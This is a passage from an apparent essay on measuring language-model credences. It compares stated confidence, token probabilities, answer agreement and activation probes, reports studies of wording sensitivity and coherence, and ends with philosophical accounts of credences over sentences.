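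The conversation before the request also affects the confidence a model states. Matta and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question, and asked for the model's confidence in each answer after it had already committed itself to that answer. They grouped the answers that meant the same and added up the stated confidence across the groups. Only one answer can be correct, so the total should be 1, but it differed from 1 by about 5 on average. A model that gives six different answers in separate conversations and calls each nearly certain will produce such a total.

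*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests the effect of such a commitment more directly. Researchers presented each of the four options of a multiple-choice question either as the model's own answer or as the user's. Confidence in the four options added up to roughly 135% to 243% when the answer was presented as the user's and 198% to 315% when it was presented as the model's, depending on the method.

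### Agreement among repeated answers

A third method puts a question to the model many times and counts matching answers:

elicited probability = number of answers that agree / number of answers

If 95 of 100 replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" are "David Fincher", the method puts the model's credence in that answer at 0.95. This doesn't require the model to report on itself, but it does require what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, meaning that the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. Believers have no general reason to behave this way. A geographer who is 70% confident that Everest is the higher of two mountains, and who wants to be right as often as possible, will answer "Everest" every time, so the method would put her credence at 1 instead of 0.7.

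Keeling and Street concentrate on the software's sampling settings. Temperature, T, determines how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. The software divides each token's score by T before converting the scores into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose that only "Everest" and "K2" are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p = 0.75 and T = 1, only "Everest" remains, so all the samples agree. A credence should belong to the model and not depend on settings the user chooses.

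Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, with no tokens excluded. This makes sense for a model fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities at that temperature are its estimates of what comes next. It is harder to justify for current chatbots, because post-training has changed those probabilities for purposes other than predicting text. Keeling and Street add that even with the best settings, we have no explanation of why credences would show up in the distribution of answers.

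Agreement predicted correctness better than the other methods in Matta and colleagues' main test, which used 1,500 short factual questions and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers. The chance that a correct answer received a higher number than an incorrect one was 0.825 for agreement, 0.596 for the normalised probability of "True" and 0.559 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is guessing. Stated confidence and the normalised probability were both close to 1 whether or not the answer was correct. However, Matta and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5, which Keeling and Street would count as a distortion.

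They also found apparent incoherence. In 31% of cases, agreement was higher on a two-step question than on its second step alone, even though the prompt for the second step supplied the answer to the first. They say this could come from incoherent credences or from a failure of sampling faithfulness, and they attribute it to the model. A third possibility is that the model has coherent credences about different propositions. Suppose the question is about the capital of the country where a poet was born. The model is 95% sure that she was born in Italy and answers "Rome". In fact she was born in Bhutan, and when the prompt supplies this, the model is only 60% sure that the capital is Thimphu. Its confidence is lower on the supposedly easier question, but its credences are coherent because they concern the capitals of different countries. With only 16 answers per question, chance would also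 produce some reversals.

Wording affects this method through both the question and the way answers are counted. Matta and colleagues used another language model to decide which answers agree, citing audits in which such sorting was about 94% accurate. That may be good enough for typical questions. But a rule for sorting replies has to treat S1 and S3 as having either the same content or different content, and the choice can change the result. If a model answers "Everest" 12 times and "Chomolungma" 4 times out of 16, agreement is 1.00 when the two names count as the same answer and 0.75 when they don't.

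### Classifiers trained on internal activations

The last method uses the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text, instead of its answers. Researchers run true and false sentences through the model and record the activations, usually for the last token at a chosen layer. They then train a small classifier to tell the vectors of true sentences from those of false ones. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers often call the weights a *truth direction*. If the classifier also works on subjects it wasn't trained on, its weights may reflect how the model represents truth.

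Levinstein and Herrmann tested such classifiers in 2023 on Meta's LLaMA 30B, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. On subjects left out of training, the classifiers were about 69% to 97% accurate. The researchers then negated sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. On the negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The classifiers had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in their negations.

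They also tried a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a classifier to give a sentence and its negation numbers that add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. Accuracy was 50% to 57%. At the last layer, sentences without a negation got 0.97 on average and sentences with one got 0.04, although about half of each kind were true, so the classifier had learned to spot the negation. Its numbers obeyed a law of probability but had almost nothing to do with truth, so coherence by itself establishes little. A classifier that tracked whether a claim is "true and commonly believed" would pass the same test, since the probability that a claim has this property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1.

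In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure on negated sentences to the models rather than the classifiers. They trained classifiers on affirmative sentences about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The classifiers did better than guessing on all six subjects for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and on none for Llama-2-7B. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the layer matters too. In a model with 32 layers, classifiers from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every negated sentence wrong, while those from the middle layers got them right. The choice of layer can't explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. The weakness of that older model, LLaMA 30B, is a better explanation, although Bao and colleagues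 did not test it.

Another approach is to include negated sentences when searching for a truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses four forms of each fact, affirmative or negated and true or false. Subtracting the average vector of the false sentences from that of the true ones gives one direction for affirmative sentences and another for negated sentences, and the sum of the two is the general truth direction. The sum cancels anything that reverses under negation and keeps anything that follows truth in both cases. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general direction computed on Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false sentences, both among affirmative sentences and among negated ones. This is less surprising than successful transfer from affirmative sentences alone would be, but it does show that the activations contain information about whether a sentence is true.

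Like negation, replacing "larger than" with "smaller than" can make a classifier fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) includes a comparison with published classifiers by Marks and Tegmark. Trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, these classifiers scored 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on a 70-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the words scored 0.00. S1 and S2 differ in the same way, so a classifier trained on "higher than" might accept S1 and reject S2.

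The wording around a sentence also affects the model's activations. Poulis and colleagues trained classifiers on bare sentences and on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple factual sentences, the two sets of classifiers found truth directions that were nearly at right angles in many layers. Differently worded instructions to judge the sentence gave similar directions, so the directions depended mainly on whether the prompt asked for a judgement. The study tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the directions may be more stable in larger models.

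A classifier that handled every wording correctly might still not measure credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. Similarly, the classifier is trained to be accurate, whatever the model does with the information. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann require that the model use the pattern of activation and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting the facts. They have since proposed conditions for attributing beliefs, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Credences also come in degrees, and a classifier could separate true from false sentences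 perfectly whether or not the model represented anything between the two.

### One sentence, three results

Suppose researchers apply the first three methods to S1 and get these invented results:

| Method | Prompt | Model's output | Elicited probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | Everest is higher than K2. True or false? | 0.776 on "True", 0.024 on "False" | 0.97 |
| Stated number | How likely is it that Everest is higher than K2? | "90%" | 0.90 |
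| Agreement | Which is higher, Everest or K2? (asked 20 times) | 16 "Everest", 2 "K2", 2 undecided | 0.80 |

Some of the spread may come from scoring and chance. Leaving out the two undecided replies raises agreement from 0.80 to 16/18, or 0.89. A model that answered "Everest" 90% of the time in the long run would give 16 or fewer such answers in 20 trials about 13% of the time. The 0.90 may reflect people's preference for round numbers, and the formula that produced the 0.97 discards a fifth of the probability.

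The model's confidence itself may also differ between the three prompts. "Which is higher, Everest or K2?" suggests some doubt about the answer, and a reader could reasonably take that as evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann mention economists who explain some framing effects in people this way. Or the model may have no credence about the mountains, in which case the numbers describe how it tends to answer.

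More data could rule out some of these explanations. If agreement rose to 0.90 after 1,000 trials, the earlier gap between agreement and the stated number was due to chance. If stated numbers fell below the probability of "True" by a similar amount across hundreds of claims, the two methods probably have different scales. But nobody can check any of the methods against an independently observed credence.

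Each method returns a number E(s, f, c), which depends on the sentence s, the frame f and the preceding context c. A credence in a claim depends on the believer and the claim alone. To get from one to the other, researchers have to select a combination of sentence, frame and context, or take a weighted average over several:

credence in the claim = w₁E(s₁, f₁, c₁) + w₂E(s₂, f₂, c₂) + …

The weights add up to 1, but before averaging, someone has to choose which sentences to include. If all six mountain sentences express one claim, equal weights on their invented probabilities (0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85) give a credence of 0.91. If only S1, S2 and S4 do, the credence is 0.93. If credences attach to sentences, the credence in S1 is 0.97, but the probabilities for S1 still need averaging across frames and contexts. Matta and colleagues define credence over classes of equivalent wordings,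 so any difference between paraphrases is evidence that the credences are incoherent or the measurement is inaccurate. The elicited probabilities are compatible with all of these groupings.

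## How far the numbers move when the wording changes

Researchers can measure how much the sentence, the frame and the context each affect an elicited probability by varying them one at a time. They also need to know how much the probability varies across identical prompts, since sampling alone can change a model's answer.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes studies from 2021 to 2025 showing that paraphrases and minor format changes could alter models' answers enough to reorder their rankings, and that small variations in political survey questions could completely change the opinions models expressed. Much of that work scored the answers, while more recent experiments examine the probabilities behind them.

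### The same claim in less familiar text

Haller and colleagues tested whether a model's information about what is true survives superficial changes to a sentence. They took true and false statements from four datasets. One contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and they made the statements for the other three by joining multiple-choice questions to one of the listed answers. They then changed one to five characters at random, inserted stray punctuation marks, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish with a translation program. The Yoda version of S1 would be "Higher than K2, Everest is".

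They obtained a number for each statement in three ways: the normalised probability that the model answers "correct" (after six worked examples), a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, and a small neural network trained on the same activations. They trained new classifiers on each altered version, so a poor result can't be due to a classifier having been trained only on normal text. They measured how well each method told true statements from false ones by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing.

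To put all the alterations on one scale, they used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text is to the model. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, perplexity was higher for statements whose word sequences were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69, which is reasonable support for the measure.

On the simple statements in their original form, all three methods gave an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The AUC fell as the text became less familiar. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUC against perplexity, so a slope of 0 would mean that unfamiliar wording does not lower the AUC. The slope was −0.64 for the probability of "correct", and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two classifiers (the paper's text and tables disagree about which classifier has which). On questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, that the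 model answered correctly, the slope was −0.67 for both the probability of "correct" and the neural network, slightly steeper than on the full set.

These slopes are better for ranking models than for measuring how much harm a rewording does. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one of them is −5.30, and with a single predictor a slope standardised in the usual way can't go below −1.

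Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the ten models, had the steepest slope for the neural network on the simple statements, at −1.53 against about −0.45 for the 8B and 3B versions. The linear classifier's slope was −0.98 for the 70B model and just under −0.5 for the two smaller ones. For the probability of "correct", the 70B model's slope was shallower than the 8B model's, at −0.37 against −0.64. So the classifiers trained on the larger model's activations held up worse under unfamiliar wording, even though its answers held up better.

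I would not conclude that larger models store facts less robustly.

The comparison has only one model of that size, and the method may put it at a disadvantage. Haller and colleagues took activations from layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and from two layers near the end, and kept whichever worked best on the original statements. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so they skipped more than 40 in the middle, and Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer can decide whether a classifier works. A flat slope can also mislead, because a classifier that starts out weak has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama out of the comparison for this reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 on the original statements. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, looked the most robust, with a slope of −0.07 for the neural network, but its slopes for the linear classifier were 0.00 on all four datasets,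 as they would be if the classifier had learned nothing.

Some of the alterations may also change the claim, since one wrong character can turn "K2" into "K3". Translation, the closest match to S5, lowered the neural network's AUC for Llama 3.1 8B more than the small change in perplexity would predict. This suggests the model's information about a claim is harder to recover from the French sentence than from the English one, although mistranslations may account for part of the loss.

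Haller and colleagues also tested negated statements, which are not equivalent to the originals. "Everest is not higher than K2" has the opposite truth value from S1, so a coherent believer gives it a different credence. They found that classifiers retrained on negated statements did as well as before, while the probability of "correct" became noticeably less accurate. The retrained classifiers' success suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann saw came from applying classifiers to sentences unlike those they were trained on.

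AUC can stay the same when the numbers move. Suppose typos lower the number for S1 from 0.97 to 0.80 and raise the number for "K2 is higher than Everest" from 0.03 to 0.20. Both move by 17 percentage points, but the true statement still has the higher number, so the AUC for this pair is unchanged. A fall in AUC means some true and false statements have changed places in the ranking, but it doesn't show how far the number for any one claim moved.

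### The same claim inside a different question

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models by changing the frame while keeping the claim the same. It is a small, single-author preprint, but it offers a method for separating unstable answers from inconsistent ones.

In one of its items, the prompt contains several sources' reports about whether a textile plant will close, together with a record of how often some of them have been right. Every source is either careful or careless, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a source called the Gazette is careful or careless, and the probability of closure on each of those assumptions. The law of total probability connects the answers:

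P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

With the correct values, the right-hand side is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A coherent model's direct answer equals the figure that its other four answers imply, even if all five are wrong.

Potash used log-odds to measure the gap between the probability a model gave directly and the one its other answers implied. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. If a model answered 35% directly and its other answers implied 30.7%, the gap would be about 0.20. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

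For 60 items, Potash put every question in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each wording produces its own gap. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the three gaps for one item and m is their mean, then:

rewording noise² = average over items of the variance of g₁, g₂ and g₃

persistent incoherence² = (average over items of m²) − (rewording noise²) / 3

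The subtraction is needed because the mean of three noisy gaps is itself noisy, with a third of the variance of a single gap. If an item's gaps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, their mean is 0.3 and their variance is 0.03. The noise is then about 0.17, and the persistent part is the square root of 0.3² − 0.03/3, or about 0.28. If the gaps are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the noise is the same but the mean is 0, so there is no sign of persistent incoherence.

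The table gives the results for four of the models. It also converts each log-odds figure into the number of percentage points it would shift a probability of 50%.

| Model | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | 95% interval for persistent incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 (4.0 points) | 0.08 (2.0 points) | 0.5 to 3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 (8.4 points) | 0.00 (0 points) | 0 to 3.5 points |
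| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 (12.2 points) | 0.28 (7.0 points) | 2.5 to 9.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 (15.5 points) | 0.35 (8.7 points) | 3.7 to 11.8 points |

The smaller, faster models from Google and Anthropic were clearly less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The estimate for Opus is zero, but the interval includes values as high as 3.5 points. All the persistent figures come from 83 comparisons across 57 items.

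The experiment doesn't justify the name "rewording noise", because Potash put each wording to the model only once, and these models can answer the same prompt differently each time. The scatter therefore combines the effects of wording and sampling, and the experiment can't separate them. Asking each wording ten times would help, because the variation within a wording would measure the effect of sampling, and any extra variation between wordings would measure the effect of wording.

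The table shows the noise in the gap, which combines five answers in the plant example, not the noise in any single answer. If the direct answer and the implied figure vary independently, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, so a single answer varies less than the table suggests. Haiku's answer to one question probably doesn't shift by 15 points whenever "What is the probability that" becomes "How likely is it that".

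The noise depended heavily on whether the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities or used phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". For Opus, it was 0.07 with numbers and 0.43 with only descriptions, or about 2 and 11 percentage points near 50%. Six of the seven models were noisier with verbal descriptions. Wording and chance have less room to affect an answer that follows from a calculation.

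Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26 and similar noise, but GLM's persistent incoherence was only 0.11, with an interval that includes zero. Averaging several answers would therefore probably remove much of GLM's inconsistency but less of Gemini's. A fixed correction wouldn't help Gemini much either, since its direct answers were above its own implied figures for some items and below them for others.

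More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900, yet DeepSeek was less coherent. Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model and found that wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The size of the gap was related to accuracy, though. The direct answer's average error was roughly two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

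### A claim and its negation

The probabilities of S1 and "Everest is not higher than K2" should add up to 1. This tests coherence instead of equivalence, but it has the practical advantage that we know how the numbers should be related even when we don't know the correct answer.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this test on two systems in September 2026. TypeSafe's Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model with public weights. The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most of them, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs.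 They measured Qwen's probability both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and from a number that Qwen stated.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen, next-token probability | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

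Li and colleagues measured how much results vary when the same request is repeated, which Potash's design leaves out. They sent every request to Jev twice and calculated that repetition alone would produce a gap of 0.013, about a fifth of the gap they observed. For Qwen's next-token probabilities, they repeated 20 items and calculated a gap of 0.006 from repetition alone, compared with an observed gap of 0.293. Sampling alone can't account for either observed gap.

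Qwen's two rows matter most for the question of belief. Measured by next-token probabilities, the model rejected both a label and its negation in 41% of pairs, but it leaned towards accepting both when it stated a number. For the label "entailment", its next-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation. If Qwen had a single incoherent credence function, both methods should have shown the same incoherence. At least one method therefore adds its own distortion, and Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the method.

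Jev's gaps were largest when it was least confident, averaging 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half and 0.018 when that probability was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's next-token gaps did not shrink as its confidence rose. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for a claim and its negation almost perfectly, so not every model fails this test.

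*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, October 2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It studies simulations of public opinion, in which each simulated person reads other people's probabilities for a claim and updates his or her own. In one case, a sealed box contains a token that is either red or blue. The model reads that the person it is simulating gives "the token is red" a probability of 0.25 and that four others give it 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the mirrored request, the claim is "the token is blue", the person's probability is 0.75 and the others' are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The two requests contain the same information, so the model's two answers should add up to 1.

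For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than the one Li and colleagues tested, the paired probabilities added up to 1.18 on average over 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the average sum was 1.19. The average distance from 1 was 0.33 rather than 0.19 because some sums were below 1. Imel and Qi found the same kind of failure in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 24 invented cases with exactly two outcomes. But when the prompt included evidence that settled the matter, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs and 210 of Llama's added up to exactly 1.

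They repeated some requests 80 times to check for sampling noise. For Qwen with evidence, all 80 answers to each request were identical, so sampling noise can't explain its gap there. Llama's answers varied, but the gap between their averages was still 0.168, compared with 0.184 for individual pairs of answers. Reminding the models that the probabilities of complementary claims add up to 1 did not reliably make them more consistent. Gemma improved, but Llama with evidence stayed about as inconsistent as before, and Qwen's gap without evidence grew by about 0.1.

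Difficulty with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation, since "red" and "blue" are both affirmative. But the mirrored request changes every probability in the prompt as well as the claim. A model biased towards the higher figures in its prompt would produce sums above 1 even if it treated the two claims about the token consistently. The model is also prompted to simulate a participant, so its answer is at best an estimate of someone else's credence. Imel and Qi say that interpreting these reports as internal beliefs would need more evidence.

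The inconsistencies affect the simulations either way. Imel and Qi started two populations from mirrored states, gave them the same evidence and fed the models' answers back in for five rounds. The populations should have remained mirror images, but for all three models they did not.

### Two descriptions of one event

Comparing two sentences that say the same thing, such as S1 and S2, tests more directly whether probabilities attach to sentences than comparing a claim with its negation, because a claim and its negation differ in content on any view.

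As a control, Imel and Qi reworded each claim without changing its meaning or any of the numbers in the prompt. The answers moved by between a tenth and a half of the amount by which the sums in the mirrored test differed from 1. With evidence, Qwen's sums differed from 1 by 0.17 on average, so paraphrase would have moved this small model's answers by a modest amount, between 0.02 and 0.09.

Li and colleagues tested a pair of descriptions that came closer to logical equivalence. Since exactly one of three labels applies, "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" are true in the same cases. The probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and by 0.106 for Qwen's next-token method. Jev's probabilities for identical requests differed by only 0.012. Both systems tended to give the "either Y or Z" version the lower probability. Support theory, a psychological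 account, predicts the opposite for people, because spelling out the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely.

The two descriptions are equivalent only given the rule that exactly one label applies. The prompt includes this rule in every question, but a model that ignored it could treat the descriptions as different claims without contradicting itself. S1 and S2 are equivalent just from the meanings of "higher" and "lower".

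The probability a model gives a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities it gives the specific categories inside it, but the two can differ substantially. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, measured this mismatch by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is complete disagreement. Across 2,500 examples from three datasets, Jev's average mismatch was between 0.219 and 0.349, depending on the dataset. For Laya, an open model with a similar interface, it was between 0.424 and 0.689.

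These figures probably overstate the incoherence. When one customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the specific category "pay bill" a probability of 1.000. Asked for a broad category, it preferred "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero, although bill payments belong to "banking" in the dataset. In ordinary English, an electricity bill is a utility bill. The two answers contradict each other only under the dataset's definitions, which the question did not include, so Jev may have understood "banking" more narrowly.

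None of these five studies compares a claim with one that uses another name for the same thing (S3), with its double negation (S4) or with a version that has a truth of arithmetic attached (S6). Li and colleagues did check negated labels that resemble double negatives, such as "not contradiction", but they compared the probabilities of those labels with that of the original label, not with that of an equivalent sentence. A useful test of S3 would first check that the model knows Chomolungma is Everest, then ask for the probabilities of S1 and S3 many times each.

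### The same sentence in a different format

Numbers also move when every sentence in the prompt stays the same. Joy listed the answer options for 90 of the examples in four new orders, without changing the text or the options' names. Jev's preferred answer changed most often on TREC, the dataset of factual questions, where it changed in 20.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.8% on the two datasets of requests to assistants. Laya's preferred answer changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

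Joy also repeated identical requests to Jev. Its preferred answer changed in 1 of 60 comparisons on TREC and in none on the other two datasets, and its probabilities moved about a quarter as far as they did after reordering. So the order of the options has an effect on Jev beyond chance. Joy did not run this check on Laya, whose rates were much higher.

The probabilities also change with the type of question. Li and colleagues asked for the probability of the same label in a yes-or-no question and in a question that listed all three labels. The results differed by 0.091 on average for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's next-token method. Differences in scale don't fully explain this. Jev's three yes-or-no probabilities added up to 1.14 and Qwen's to 0.71, but rescaling them to add up to 1 still left differences of 0.096 and 0.085.

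Changing the wording or format had a larger effect than exact repetition wherever researchers compared the two, so the sensitivity is not just sampling noise. Its size depends heavily on the model and the method. Scatter across three phrasings was four times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5 as for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Qwen3.8-27B's gap between a claim and its negation more than halved when the model stated a number. Reordering a list of options can also change a model's answer, so differences between S1 and S2 can't all come from their being different sentences. Anyone who assigns a separate credence to each sentence still has to explain why one sentence gets several numbers.

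## Credences assigned to sentences

Even if credences attach to sentences, the probability axioms require logically equivalent sentences to have equal credences. A believer who gives different credences to S1 ("Everest is higher than K2") and S4 ("It is not the case that Everest is not higher than K2") therefore violates the axioms, even though S1 and S4 are different sentences.

### The axioms, stated for sentences

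The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives two versions of the axioms. One assigns probabilities to sets of possible outcomes and the other to the sentences of a formal language. In the version for sentences, a function P gives each sentence a number, and:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. If T is a truth of classical logic, P(T) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

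Take any two logically equivalent sentences, A and B. Because they always have the same truth value, A is incompatible with not-B, and "A or not-B" is a logical truth. The second and third axioms then give:

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) = 1

P(B) + P(not-B) = P(B or not-B) = 1

Therefore P(A) = P(B)

The proof doesn't use propositions or possible worlds. It treats A and B as two objects and still shows that they must have the same probability, which is why Huber could call the choice between sentences and propositions mainly cosmetic. The invented probabilities of 0.97 for S1 and 0.90 for S4 break the axioms. If S4 has probability 0.90, its negation must have 0.10, and the logical truth "S1 or not-S4" would then have probability 1.07.

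So these numbers can be credences in sentences and still be incoherent. A theorist who assigns credences to sentences and keeps the standard axioms has to call 0.97 and 0.90 incoherent. She needs something like sentences to describe the mistake at all, because S1 and S4 correspond to a single set of worlds.

The axioms are more lenient about the other four sentences, because classical logic doesn't settle how they relate to S1. It leaves out the meaning of "lower", the fact that Chomolungma is Everest, the French language and the multiplication table. What limits the believer's freedom here is how sure she is of the link. For any two sentences A and B,

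|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ 1 − P(A if and only if B)

This holds because P(A) can exceed P(B) by at most the probability that A is true and B is false, in which case the two sentences disagree. The probabilities of S1 and S3 differ by 0.09, so a coherent believer with those credences can be at most 91% sure that the two sentences agree, and therefore at most 91% sure that Chomolungma is Everest.

| | Invented probability | Distance from S1 | What links it to S1 | Highest coherent credence in the link |
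|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | "Lower" is the reverse of "higher" | 0.96 |
| S3 | 0.88 | 0.09 | Chomolungma is Everest | 0.91 |
| S4 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Logic alone | None, since the two must be equal |
| S5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | The French sentence translates the English one | 0.98 |
| S6 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0.88 |

Tom, who doesn't know that George Orwell is Eric Blair, can coherently have very different credences in a sentence about Orwell and the same sentence about Blair. But if a model gives "Chomolungma is Everest" a probability of 0.99, its credences in S1 and S3 can coherently differ by at most 0.01. Researchers could check whether a model stays within this limit by asking for its probability for the identity sentence as well as for S1 and S3.

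### Counting only the worlds a believer has not ruled out

A theorist who wants to allow different credences in S1 and S4 without any fault has to weaken the coherence rule as well as assign credences to sentences. There is an independent reason to want a weaker rule. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables and is checking Peirce's law. The formula is a logical truth, so the probability axioms require her to be certain of it from the start. Yet it seems reasonable for her to be unsure at first and to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

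In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a rule that allows this. A Dutch book has to lose the bettor money in every possible world, so it matters which worlds count as possible. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.97 in S1 and 0.90 in S4 pays $97 for a bet that pays $100 if S1 is true, and sells for $90 a bet that pays $100 if S4 is true. If S1 and S4 have the same truth value, the payouts cancel out and she loses $7. If S1 were true and S4 false, she would gain $93. That world is logically impossible, so her loss is certain. But if she has not worked out what the two negations do, the bets look to her like a gamble. Hacking proposed counting the worlds that are *personally possible* for the believer, roughly those she does not know to be impossible.

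Pettigrew defends the proposal by considering other choices of which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, anyone whose sensible choice turned out badly would be irrational. If all worlds in which things keep their true identities counted, a person could be irrational merely for not knowing that the activist Stokely Carmichael was the same man as Kwame Ture. Someone who hasn't yet done a piece of logical reasoning is in a similar position. Pettigrew counts a world as personally possible until the believer's perception, reasoning or other mental processes have ruled it out, whereas Hacking defines personal possibility through knowledge.

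His rule, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) that sentences have in her personally possible worlds. For someone who hasn't yet noticed how S1 and S4 are related, there are four combinations, and the following weights produce her credences:

| S1 | S4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.90 |
| True | False | 0.07 |
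| False | True | 0.00 |
| False | False | 0.03 |

S1 is true in the first two rows, whose weights add up to 0.97, and S4 is true in the first and third, whose weights add up to 0.90. She considers the bets fair because a 7% chance of gaining $93 balances a 93% chance of losing $7. De Finetti proved that only credences of this form avoid a Dutch book over the worlds in question, and Predd and colleagues proved the matching result for the accuracy argument. Once she sees that the two negations cancel out, she can rule out the middle rows. Any weighted average of the remaining two rows gives S1 and S4 the same value, as the standard rule requires.

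The rule therefore becomes stricter as a person reasons. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". A person who hasn't noticed this has eight personally possible worlds, and the rule forbids no credences, so she may be less confident of C than of A. When she notices, four of those worlds are no longer possible for her. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal the sum.

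Sinan Dogramaci worried that a rule like this might be empty, since any logical truth could be open to doubt for someone. Pettigrew replies that this doesn't mean a single person may doubt all of them. While teaching logic, he has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world in which this fails. If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in this implication, he would break the rule.

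### Garber's unanalysed sentences

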